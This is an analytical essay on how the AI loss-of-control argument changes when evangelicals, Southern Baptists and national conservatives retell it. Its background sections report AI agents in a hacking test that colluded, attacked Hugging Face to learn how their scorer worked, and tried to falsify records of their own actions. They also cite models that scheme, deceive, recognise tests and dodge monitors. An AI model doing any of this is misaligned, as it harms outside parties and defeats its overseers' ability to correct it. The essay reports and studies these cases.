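# How AI risk messages change when they are put in populist and religious terms

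## What is the loss-of-control concern, and what would it mean to distort it?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The concern is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Since 2025, people who share it have been taking it to evangelical, Catholic and populist audiences, mostly in the United States. There it often becomes a story about idols, the Antichrist, the family, human work, or an elite of transhumanists (people who think humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits). Adaptation means restating an AI risk argument in a particular audience's terms. It can preserve the argument, drop parts of it, or replace it with a different complaint, and nobody can tell which has happened without clearly understanding the original.

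### The argument, step by step

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They choose a mathematical objective, feed the model huge amounts of data, and let an automatic procedure adjust billions or trillions of internal numbers until the outputs score well. The objective captures only part of what the developers want. For example, they may train a model to predict the next word when they want an accurate and helpful assistant. They also can't reliably determine why the finished model gave a particular answer by inspecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that developers cannot fully predict or fully control the behaviours that training produces.

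A model can pick up goals or habits that nobody intended. This mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers meant it to pursue is called misalignment. The survey describes two small laboratory cases. In one, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The survey defines the relevant abilities, including deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects. It takes no position on whether machines are conscious, and "pursues" here doesn't imply that they are.

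The third step is that correction gets harder as systems get more capable. Developers correct a model by testing it, scoring it, monitoring it and, as a last resort, switching it off. A more capable model finds more loopholes in the scoring. Models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Penalties for dodging oversight sometimes teach a model to dodge the monitor as well. With superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, the people in charge would be checking the work of a system that is also better than they are at hiding things.

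Misalignment alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The survey lists three conditions: the system must have abilities that could defeat human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have put it somewhere it can do damage. Experts disagree sharply about whether all three will ever be met at once. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble first. In February 2026 the survey reported that AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not sustain the autonomous work such a scenario needs, but that judgement was soon out of date.

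### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and told each one to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote it.

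The agents were mostly trying to get a passing grade. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to do in the required way, and agents stuck with an impossible task began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers, though OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

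This closely fits the argument's first two steps, because no human attacker directed the agents and the goal they pursued, a good score, was a proxy for what OpenAI wanted to measure. It fits the definition of loss of control less well, because people lost control only temporarily. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and although agents got into more of OpenAI's own systems over the following days, OpenAI was able to deactivate the main model involved. METR also acknowledges the limits of its inquiry. The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and the investigators had to use AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, relying on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

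A more sceptical essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), came out the day Hugging Face shut the agents out. It argues that current models show only "bounded misalignment", in which they cheat at a task or misread it but do not secretly work towards some unrelated end, and that one model can therefore safely monitor another. The incident supports the claim about misalignment, since the agents were cheating at their assigned tasks. It casts some doubt on the claim about monitoring, because hundreds of agents with different tasks colluded once they had a shared interest in beating the scorer. A monitor would not necessarily share that interest, so the essay's argument still holds, but it is less reassuring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve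 months a more capable swarm, no worse aligned than this one, might be able to take over the entire internet.

### Neighbouring worries

A retelling can easily confuse loss of control with similar fears about AI, the closest of which is misuse. If a terrorist builds a weapon with an obedient AI, that is misuse, because the AI is still under human control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes the two risks by what each depends on: misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trained the model, how well anyone can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

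Concentration of power is also different from loss of control, because the AI works as intended for a few people at everyone else's expense. Everyday harms, from a chatbot's bad medical advice to job losses, don't require a loss of control either. An AI that did exactly what its owners asked could still put many people out of work. These distinctions matter because the remedies can conflict. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that fear of a runaway or misused system is a reason to restrict access to the strongest models, while fear of a small ruling group is a reason to spread them widely.

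Experts have deliberately blurred the line between active and passive loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both AI systems actively undermining human checks and people passively ceding control, perhaps gradually, as AI gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, shifting attention from what AIs can do to what humans can no longer do. A preacher who warns a congregation against handing its judgment to machines may therefore be closer to the technical literature than someone from an AI lab would assume. The five questions below use the active kind as their standard because advocates brought that argument to these audiences first, but the passive kind can fairly be counted as part of the same concern.

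### Frames and populism

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects the problem, the cause, the moral judgment and the remedy. This definition follows Entman's *Framing* (1993). In his cold war example, American news would present a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment, and American support for the other side as the remedy. Framing can have large effects even when the facts stay the same. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Entman describes, 72 per cent of people chose a programme that would save 200 out of 600 patients for certain, but only 22 per cent chose the same programme when told that 400 would die. Entman argues that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

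Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, in *Populism*, call it a "thin-centered" ideology because it can't answer most political questions alone and is nearly always combined with a fuller set of beliefs. Alberto Fujimori combined it with free-market economics in Peru in the 1990s, and Hugo Chávez combined it with radical left-wing politics in Venezuela in the next decade. *Voices of the Peoples*, which compares populists in Europe and Latin America, likewise attributes the differences between right-wing and left-wing cases mainly to the attached ideology. When applied to AI, left-wing populism lends itself to a story of billionaires against workers, and right-wing populism to one of a rootless or godless class against nation, faith and family. Few people call themselves populists, and the word is usually an insult, but this report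 uses it only to describe the structure of an argument.

Populism draws a moral line between the people and the elite, so a populist account of a danger tends to attribute it to the bad character of those in charge. The loss-of-control argument does not depend on anyone having bad character.

### Five questions for judging a retelling

Fidelity is how far an adapted message keeps the substance of the loss-of-control concern. Five questions test it, and the original argument answers them like this:

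1. What does the harm? The AI system itself, acting on goals or habits its makers did not intend.
2. By what route? Training instils the wrong goal, and the system's own abilities then defeat attempts to correct it.
3. Would it happen even with well-meaning builders? Yes. Greed and haste raise the odds, but careful people with good motives could still get it wrong.
4. How bad and lasting is it? Possibly as bad as human extinction, and in any case very costly or impossible to reverse.
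5. What remedy follows? Something that acts on the systems or on the pace of building them: better alignment methods, outside inspection, a working means of shutdown, a slowdown or a ban.

A statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, keeps the concern intact. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." In this account, the harm comes from the AI because nobody knows how to align it. Hubinger answers the third question unusually directly by vouching for the builders' good faith alongside the warning. His preceding sentence, about AI killing all humans, gives the severity, so only the remedy is missing.

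The next example loses it. *AI takeover*, an article in the British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now, gathered responses to the same warnings. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, answered that since the Tower of Babel "human beings have seen technology as a way to build fame and fortune" and to find security outside God. In this account, people do the harm through pride. Nothing in the sentence suggests that a humble builder would be in danger or how bad things might get, and the advice that follows is to tread carefully. Wilkinson was giving a newspaper his own view and had not set out to restate Anthropic's. Most Christian teaching also holds that sin is not confined to villains, and that well-meaning people overrate their own mastery too. A Christian reader could add that step, and Babel would then convey the third answer rather well, but the printed sentence does not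 include it.

### Omission, substitution and correction

A retelling can depart from the original in three different ways. One is omission, which leaves a question unanswered. Every short message omits something, but some omissions do more harm than others. The remedy missing from Hubinger's message is easy to fill in, but when a message leaves the third question unanswered, the audience may fill in a culprit of its own.

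Substitution replaces the loss-of-control concern with another one. In the same article, the research scientist John Wyatt grants that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, "especially when in the hands of unscrupulous and evil-intentioned human beings." This shifts the emphasis from loss of control to misuse, though "especially" implies that the damage could also happen without malicious users. Wyatt also says openly that talk of human extinction seems overblown, and the biophysicist David Watts, also quoted there, holds that belief in inevitable superintelligence is a myth resting on a materialist worldview. Neither view is a distortion, because a person can reject an argument without misreporting it.

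Third, the retelling may improve on the original. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be permitted to police itself. This argument sounds populist and is about money and power, but it leaves the first two answers unchanged. Karpf corrects the fifth by asking who gets to apply the remedy, and the argument helps explain why a company might release a system it cannot control. Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can worsen the risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that spend heavily on safety may lose ground to those that move fast. A rough way to tell whether a retelling adds to the original concern or replaces it is to imagine decent people running the companies. If the message still implies danger,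 the original concern has survived.

Fidelity measures how much of an argument a message preserves, so a message can be perfectly faithful to an argument that is wrong. The laboratory researchers also frame the concern in a particular way, since they focus on the machine and say little about who profits. Their critics may be right that this is a fault.

### From the evangelical letter to the September warnings

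In May 2025 a group of evangelical leaders sent President Trump a letter on AI. The events that made loss of control widely discussed came a year later, in quick succession. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The Council on Foreign Relations judged it arguably the most important development in a month when the company was also fighting the government over access to its models. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged it on 22 July, and a day later a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to let the government order a rogue model shut down, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). By the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for the US government's help with a slowdown,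 according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes. It also covers the following Tuesday, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were all talking about future systems. TechSpot reported that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and feared a superintelligence that emerges once AI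 improves itself.

Critics called the warning hype meant to raise valuations and attract rules that favour the biggest firms. Coxon replied, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that leaving after four months at a company where shares vest at six meant having no equity to inflate. That rules out the financial motive for Coxon, but not for colleagues who stayed. By then the resignation post had more than 115 million views. Amodei called for a slowdown that weekend. On Monday 14 September, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

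## What changed when the argument was first put to evangelicals and national conservatives?

On 21 May 2025, nearly sixteen months before President Trump called AI takeover a hoax, two evangelical ministers with ties to him published an open letter to the White House that raised the fear of machines nobody can control. Johnnie Moore heads the Congress of Christian Leaders, founded a public relations firm, and sat on an evangelical board for Trump's first presidential campaign. Samuel Rodriguez heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at the 2017 inauguration. Their letter was a friendly message about American leadership that included one sentence of the loss-of-control argument. That September, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised the same fear at a conference of national conservatives. He explained much more of the argument, then used it to attack a long list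 of opponents.

### The letter to the "AI President"

The full text is on the Future of Life Institute's page *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). The signatories address Trump as "the AI President" and as the world's leader "by Divine Providence". They believe the Lord has positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. They describe themselves as pro-science and pro-prosperity, and they want the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not slow down. They write that America must win the AI race, but not "at any cost".

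The signatories then warn against building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control," though they want America to move fast on AI tools for medicine and other practical uses. The AFP news agency, in a story published by Business Report as *Pope's call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders* (2025), recognised the warning as the language of Silicon Valley's "AI doomers". The signatories make a modest request. They suggest that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, and include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern is not commercial.

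The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risk that advanced AI poses to human existence, hosted the letter's page, and its representatives shared the letter with journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. On the day the letter came out, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, joined Moore in Washington on a panel about AI and religious liberty, which the Institute's head of religious outreach moderated. Seven months earlier, Tegmark had told a Vatican audience that the Church should draw a line between helpful AI tools and the "hubristic pursuit" of a digital god that people could lose control of, according to the Institute's *Traditional Religions on AI Futures*. The letter's key sentence draws the same line. The idea may therefore have come from the Institute, but the similarity doesn't show who drafted the sentence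 or that the ministers merely lent their names. Moore stayed involved, and in October 2025 he signed a joint statement in Rome calling for AI to stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

That one sentence does surprisingly well on the five questions. It identifies the machine as the source of the danger, and "nobody" covers careful builders as well as careless ones, which answers the third question. But it doesn't explain how the danger would arise. A reader would not learn that developers train these systems without fully understanding them, or why a smarter machine would be harder to correct. On severity, the signatories rely on other people's warnings, citing researchers who fear "massive human suffering", Bill Gates on mass unemployment, and Sam Altman on the end of the world. They also soften Altman's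 2015 remark. In AFP's version, AI will "most likely" end the world, but the letter says only that he finds this plausible.

The remedy changes most. The original argument leads to measures that act on the systems themselves or on the pace of building them. The ministers' sentence, read literally, rules out a whole class of machine, but an advisory council couldn't enforce that, and the ministers explicitly reject a slowdown. The sentence is also hard to reconcile with their insistence on winning. Perrigo notes that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI that can do any task better than a human expert. If winning means reaching AGI first, the signatories are endorsing a race to build something they object to. They could mean that America should win by building the best tools, but they leave Trump free to take winning to mean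 reaching AGI first.

They also add two concerns of their own. They want to keep AI away from "nefarious actors" who would misuse it, and they write that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which nobody needs to work. Each concern has its own sentence, so neither replaces the warning about control.

The warning came across less accurately once people began to paraphrase it. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He listed weaponised AI, disruption to knowledge work and "uncontrollable machines" as risks, and warned against repeating the "bad, paranoid policy" that had, in his account, stopped American nuclear power for thirty years. He told AFP that the current risk was "way too high to be tolerable", but the danger he described was concentration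 of power, with individuals assuming "godlike powers" and making decisions for everyone else. Fox News reported that the leaders had warned of technology advancing at an "out-of-control pace", which described a loss of control over the speed of progress rather than over the machines. Fox also printed the original sentence in full, so a careful reader could still recover its meaning. The sentence was short enough to quote, and that probably did more to preserve the warning than anything the ministers said about it afterwards.

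Trump's later position resembles the letter without its warning. In September 2026, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Nothing connects that post to the letter, but the ministers had told Trump that Providence had chosen him to guide AI, and a president who believed that could easily conclude that he didn't need a council.

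### Miller's five ruins

In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Geoffrey Miller (2025) tried to persuade the audience that superintelligence is a "false god" that would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Miller teaches at the University of New Mexico and worked on neural networks as a graduate student. The conference is an annual gathering of the nationalist wing of the American right. About 1,200 people had registered that year, including many Trump administration staff. Miller posted the full text of the talk on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for years.

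Miller begins with survival and stays close to the original argument there. He explains that developers train these systems instead of coding them, which produces over a trillion numerical connections that would take a person about 130,000 years to read aloud. He says that nobody knows how the systems work or how to align them with human interests, and that a superintelligence people cannot understand, predict or control might exterminate everyone. He puts the chance at well over 50 per cent. He leaves out the step about correction and does not explain why testing and monitoring would fail against a more capable system.

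This part takes up roughly a seventh of the talk. Miller then tells the audience that he is moving on because people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, and that he will instead describe what happens if humanity survives and the industry gets its best case.

He adds that students already use AI to cheat, and that superintelligent tutors would let the companies teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". At work, superintelligences would be like immigrants who never assimilate and multiply by the billion, until every family depends on welfare that the AI companies pay for. Artificial lovers would be so attentive that no human could compete. On religion, he says most American AI developers are "liberal Bay Area atheists" who hope to summon a "sand-god", so called because silicon comes from sand.

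Most of these harms come from AI that works as intended. The AI tutors teach what their owners want taught, the AI workers do every job well, and the AI lovers please their users. Miller is open about changing the subject, so these harms add to the argument about losing control of AI more than they replace it. But a listener who forgot the first few minutes would remember a case against superintelligence that didn't involve loss of control.

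The previous section's rough test was to imagine decent people running the companies. For this audience, the equivalent is to suppose devout national conservatives ran them. The extinction argument would stand, because they would have no better idea how to align a superintelligence. Most of the argument about work would stand too, since a machine that can do any job displaces workers whoever owns it. But the complaint about education would no longer apply, because the tutors would teach the Christian faith, and many people in the room might want one. The attack on the developers' atheism would no longer apply either, although a believer could still object to building something that people might worship.

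So Miller answers the third question in two ways. Early in the talk, he attributes the danger to ignorance that everyone shares. By the end, he wants the audience to treat developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith", and to call superintelligence evil as well as risky. A serious argument supports the second answer. Miller observes that the heads of the major AI companies have themselves warned of extinction, and a person who believes that warning and builds anyway may not count as well-meaning. On that view, developers are guilty because what they are building is dangerous. The talk's remarks about LSD and tantric sex at Burning Man are separate from this argument, because their truth doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

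Miller's reply to the China objection depends more than any other part of his talk on the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence. The objection is that China will build superintelligence first if America stops. He answers that the two countries are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain, and that "the only winner of an AI arms race would be the ASI itself" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This reply would fail if a superintelligence would be obedient, because it would then be a prize worth racing for. Moore and Rodriguez had not discussed the race. Miller also says that neither country would be tempted to cheat on a ban once both understood the danger, but a government that thought it could control the system would still be tempted.

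He calls for an immediate worldwide halt to superintelligence, backed by regulation and treaties, which is recognisably the original remedy in its strictest form. He would exempt narrow AI, and mentions that he advises a company that uses it for matchmaking. His addition to the original remedy is a campaign to stigmatise and ostracise anyone trying to build superintelligence.

Miller also overstates how many people agree with him, a fault the five questions don't cover. He told the conference that almost everyone in AI understands superintelligence to be Russian roulette with the whole species, and that people who know more about AI generally think doom more likely. Experts disagree sharply. When a sceptical reader later asked for evidence, Miller narrowed the second claim to people who know more about AI *risk and safety*, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to study those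 subjects.

One Christian report of the conference hints that Miller's denunciation of the developers was more likely to be repeated than his extinction argument. Brad Littlejohn's article in WORLD, *The right's looming war over AI*, quotes the denunciation and leaves out the extinction argument. Littlejohn argues that a person can denounce a business model or an ideology without denouncing a technology as such, and he gives two other speakers as examples: the entrepreneur Tim Estes, who attacked the AI companies' business model, and Senator Josh Hawley, who attacked transhumanism. Miller had also attacked the technology, but the article reports only his attack on the developers.

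### The quarrel over "Rationalists"

In his passage on religion, Miller told the conference that faith in a superintelligent saviour is the common denominator among "tech bros, AI devs, VCs, Rationalists, and effective accelerationists". Effective accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible, while many Rationalists oppose building superintelligence at all. The Rationalists are a loose community, centred on LessWrong, that tries to reason more carefully, and much of the early thinking about losing control of AI came from them.

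Kaj Sotala, who writes on LessWrong, replied that he had expected to applaud the post, since appealing to conservatives in their own language seemed like a good goal. Instead he found Miller "demonizing" everyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community. Sotala couldn't see how this would build a coalition. He expected that anyone the talk persuaded would discount the people who had worked hardest on technical safety and governance.

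Miller stood by his position. He answered that regulation and treaties are not enough, so campaigners must stigmatise "anyone associated with building AGI/ASI", which he described as the main social power they have. He sees no prospect that technical safety work will slow the companies down, and thinks it often amounts to "safety-washing" that makes them look responsible while they press ahead. He thinks many rationalists are naive about this. Later in the discussion he also defended his wording, arguing that a common denominator implies overlap, not that every rationalist agrees. He considers himself a rationalist in many ways and credits many others with essential work on AI risk, but says some have taken jobs at AI companies or come to welcome humanity's replacement by machines.

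Sotala's summary was slightly unfair because it said Miller had named rationalists among groups trying to destroy religion. The passage accuses them of holding traditional religion in contempt and putting a substitute in its place. But Sotala was right on the main point. Most people at the conference had probably never heard of rationalists, and from that sentence they could only have concluded that rationalists worship the thing Miller wanted to stop. They could not have worked out the overlap Miller had in mind. Earlier in the talk, he had cited twenty years of research on extinction risk and the estimates of AI safety experts. The audience could not have known that many of those experts belonged to the community he then put on the list.

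Miller's point about safety-washing deserves more consideration than the list does. Like Karpf's question about whether the industry should police itself, it concerns who can be trusted with the remedy, and it is compatible with the original argument about the machine. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Miller that he supported social penalties for people *responsible* for building superintelligence, but that "associated with" would also include people working to stop it. Miller largely agreed, and said that only those trying to build a "Sand God" needed the stigma. He could have made that distinction on stage with very little loss to the talk.

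Sotala also questioned the accuracy of Miller's claim that the big AI companies want users to have their most intimate relationships with machines. Sotala thought the claim fitted xAI's companion feature, and added Meta after another reader's prompting. But Sotala did not think it fitted OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which at the time trained their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play.

Miller had called people traitors for building superintelligence. A year later, the Trump administration made a similar charge against people who wanted to slow it down. Neither accusation depends on what superintelligence would do. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good,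 and it has helped to fund AI safety work. Trump's adviser David Sacks placed groups linked to it in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants to hold America back. Miller, who is an effective altruist as well as a conservative and an agnostic, objected in *Geoffrey Miller's Quick takes* that the administration was portraying the movement as treasonous, and he urged its members to fight back.

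## Does calling AI an idol or a mere tool leave room for a machine that acts on its own?

Miller called superintelligence a false god, and Moore and Rodriguez separated useful AI tools from machines nobody can control. Both ideas were already familiar to Protestants, who often talk about AI as an idol that people will worship or a tool that people will use well or badly. These descriptions are about what people do, while the loss-of-control argument is about a machine doing harm that nobody chose. It isn't obvious that either description leaves room for such a machine.

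### What Protestants mean by an idol

In *AI Is Impressive. But It’s Not Transcendent*, an essay for the evangelical website The Gospel Coalition, Chancey defines idolatry as "seeking what only God can provide in something that isn't God himself." Under this definition, money, a political movement or a technology can be an idol. The pastor Douglas Wilson notes in *AI-dolatry* that the apostle Paul called greed idolatry, yet Christians still have to handle money. Wilson therefore distinguishes idols that believers must smash, such as a statue of Baal, from idols they must demote to their proper place. He thinks AI, like money, needs to be demoted.

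People who call AI an idol usually cite Psalm 115. The psalmist mocks silver and gold idols that have mouths but can't speak and ears but can't hear, then warns that people who make idols become like them. Chancey pairs the psalm with Isaiah 44, in which a carpenter burns half a tree to warm himself and cook his meat, carves the rest into a god, and begs it to save him. Both halves are the same wood, and only the carpenter's attitude to them differs.

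Chancey's argument applies even if AI is powerful and its abilities are real. He says Isaiah's idol would still be an idol if it could talk, see and reason, because the fault lay in giving a created thing the trust that belongs to its Creator. The psalmist's warning about the makers adds a practical concern. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan took it to mean that people come to resemble the technologies they embrace, and Christian critics of AI now quote him often. On that reading, people who let a machine do their judging gradually lose the ability to judge, which is close to the passive kind of loss of control.

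### The tool, and whether tools are neutral

In the mere-tool view, AI has no agency, so any good or harm comes from its users and makers. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel who now heads technology at the Christian AI company Gloo, said in an October 2025 speech: "technology is neutral. It's neither good nor bad." He said what matters is how people shape and use it. Smith (2025) quotes the speech in *Should Christians Harness AI Chatbots As A Force For Good?* to attack it.

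The view has the great merit of keeping people responsible. If a machine can't be guilty, its makers and users have to answer for what it does, and no company can blame its model. That is a good rule for AI risk, because developers who must answer even for behaviour nobody asked for have a strong reason to be careful. People can also hold others responsible for a tool without thinking the tool is safe.

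Smith, a Christian software engineer whose articles appear on the website Mind Matters, calls the claim of neutrality the "tool trope". He argues that chatbots are deceptive by design because they speak as if someone were there, which roads and printing presses do not do. He finds this a particularly serious way to win misplaced trust because Christians believe that language is part of how humans reflect God.

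In *Gen AI*, Smith answers two Christians who disagreed with him. Jay Owen had written that AI is morally neutral and that the user's heart determines its value. Cannon Hackett had asked Smith to separate the beliefs of AI's makers from the technology itself. Hackett argued that the Nazis built rockets for evil and NASA used them for good, so Christians should ask whether a particular AI suits a particular use.

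Hackett is right that a builder's worldview doesn't determine what the product will do. But the comparison with rockets fails for loss of control, because a rocket that can't reach its target doesn't look for another way to succeed. OpenAI was running a legitimate security test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Judging AI one use at a time offers little protection if the system can stray from the use its owner chose.

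Smith comes very close to the original argument when he cites *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* to justify the word "deception". In that study, computer scientists tested whether AI models would secretly pursue goals of their own. Once OpenAI's o1 had started scheming, it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions. This is evidence of misalignment, but Smith uses it to warn Christians against trusting chatbots with the words they use in ministry. In his account, people are harmed through their own use of chatbots, so a family that never used one would avoid most of the harm, but abstaining wouldn't protect them from the consequences of humans losing control of AI.

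### Southern Baptist statements from 2019 to 2026

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has produced a series of documents on AI. Its Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019, with about 65 initial endorsers, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). The full text is an appendix to *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches.

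The 2019 signatories reject the neutral version of the mere-tool view, since they "deny that the use of AI is morally neutral". They also expect AI that "will far surpass many human abilities". They say no one should use technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity. They insist on human oversight of lethal force and rule out giving governing authority to AI, however advanced.

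In each of these articles, though, a person uses the AI or delegates to it. The signatories forbid people to hand over control but never consider a system that takes control on its own. Their remedy for biased AI, "continual human oversight", likewise assumes that humans will remain able to oversee it.

The signatories also tell Christians not to fear "the future or any technological development", because God is sovereign. In the last article they add that nothing people create can thwart God's plan or "supplant humanity as his image bearers". These claims concern God's purposes and humanity's standing before God. They don't rule out extinction, and Christians who share these beliefs still worry about nuclear war. But a reader could easily take the claims as a promise that AI will never wipe people out, and the signatories do nothing to prevent that misreading.

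In 2019, mainly specialists worried about losing control of AI, so its omission from the statement is understandable. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the text, told Christianity Today that it was rather "anemic" about how sin affects AI development. A longer discussion of developers' failings might have brought the signatories closer to the problem of control.

The omission is harder to explain in the AI resolution that delegates to the denomination's annual meeting passed in June 2023. Two weeks earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a widely reported statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the resolution, which ERLC also reprints, the delegates warned of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" if AI is "not utilized with godly wisdom and discernment", which makes the danger a result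 of unwise use. They did ask leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care", which leaves room for measures against loss of control without mentioning it. They also affirmed that God will bring the world to its end in his own time and way.

The commission's researchers came closer in their 2025 guide, at least in their wording. They write that the purpose of technology "will not always align" with the Christian calling to love God and neighbour. "Align" is also a term in AI research, but the purpose they mean is efficiency, a value they think the surrounding culture builds into its tools. They accept that a tool can push its users towards ends they didn't choose, but they don't consider a system whose ends neither its users nor its makers chose.

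Most of the guide is practical advice on twelve situations a church might face, such as a pastor tempted to let AI draft a sermon or a teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot. The guide mentions AI "agents" only in the teenager's case. There the researchers complain that companies are passing off dealings with machines as normal human contact, and they remind parents that these systems "are merely machines". That is sensible advice for parents, but it doesn't help anyone judge what an agent might do with access to a computer network.

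Southern Baptist leaders met in April 2026 to draft the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). Lifeway, the denomination's publishing arm, released it in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The principal drafter was Jason Thacker, who had worked at the ethics commission when it released the 2019 statement. The leaders again deny that technology is morally neutral. They write that it has "unintended consequences that cannot always be foreseen", which is the closest any of these documents comes to describing harm that nobody chose. They also write that AI tools "are not moral subjects" and that, because God controls AI's development, "nothing will be created that surprises Him", which still leaves room for AI to surprise its developers.

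The Brentwood leaders were writing about ministry, which is also the subject of the 2025 guide. Advice on preaching and counselling doesn't need a passage on superintelligence. The omission is harder to excuse in the 2019 and 2023 documents, which also addressed governments and industry.

### When the idol can answer back

Psalm 115 mocks idols because they can't do anything. A congregation that hears AI called an idol may therefore conclude that the machine is powerless and that the only danger comes from the people who worship it. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, posted on 5 September, the blogger religionprof (2026) was mainly concerned that humans would treat their own handiwork as divine, not that AI "will become sentient and rebel". The two worries are compatible, because people could worship a machine that was also escaping their control, and their devotion would make them slower to switch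 it off.

Chancey sees that the psalm no longer fits perfectly, since "our idols can talk back." He answers that a capable idol is more seductive than a dumb one. That keeps the charge of idolatry intact, but the danger still depends on people worshipping the machine. Chancey also notes that some researchers believe they are building something that will either save humanity or destroy it, and he calls this the language of eschatology (the study of last things) rather than engineering. He may well be right about their tone, but it isn't evidence for or against their prediction, and a reader could mistake his classification of the warning for an answer to it.

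Chancey's best addition to the original argument comes from the Book of Acts, where the silversmiths of Ephesus riot against Paul because his preaching threatens both their trade in idols and the honour of their goddess. Chancey sees the same mixture of profit and devotion in the AI industry, which would help explain why people who believe their own warnings about AI keep building it.

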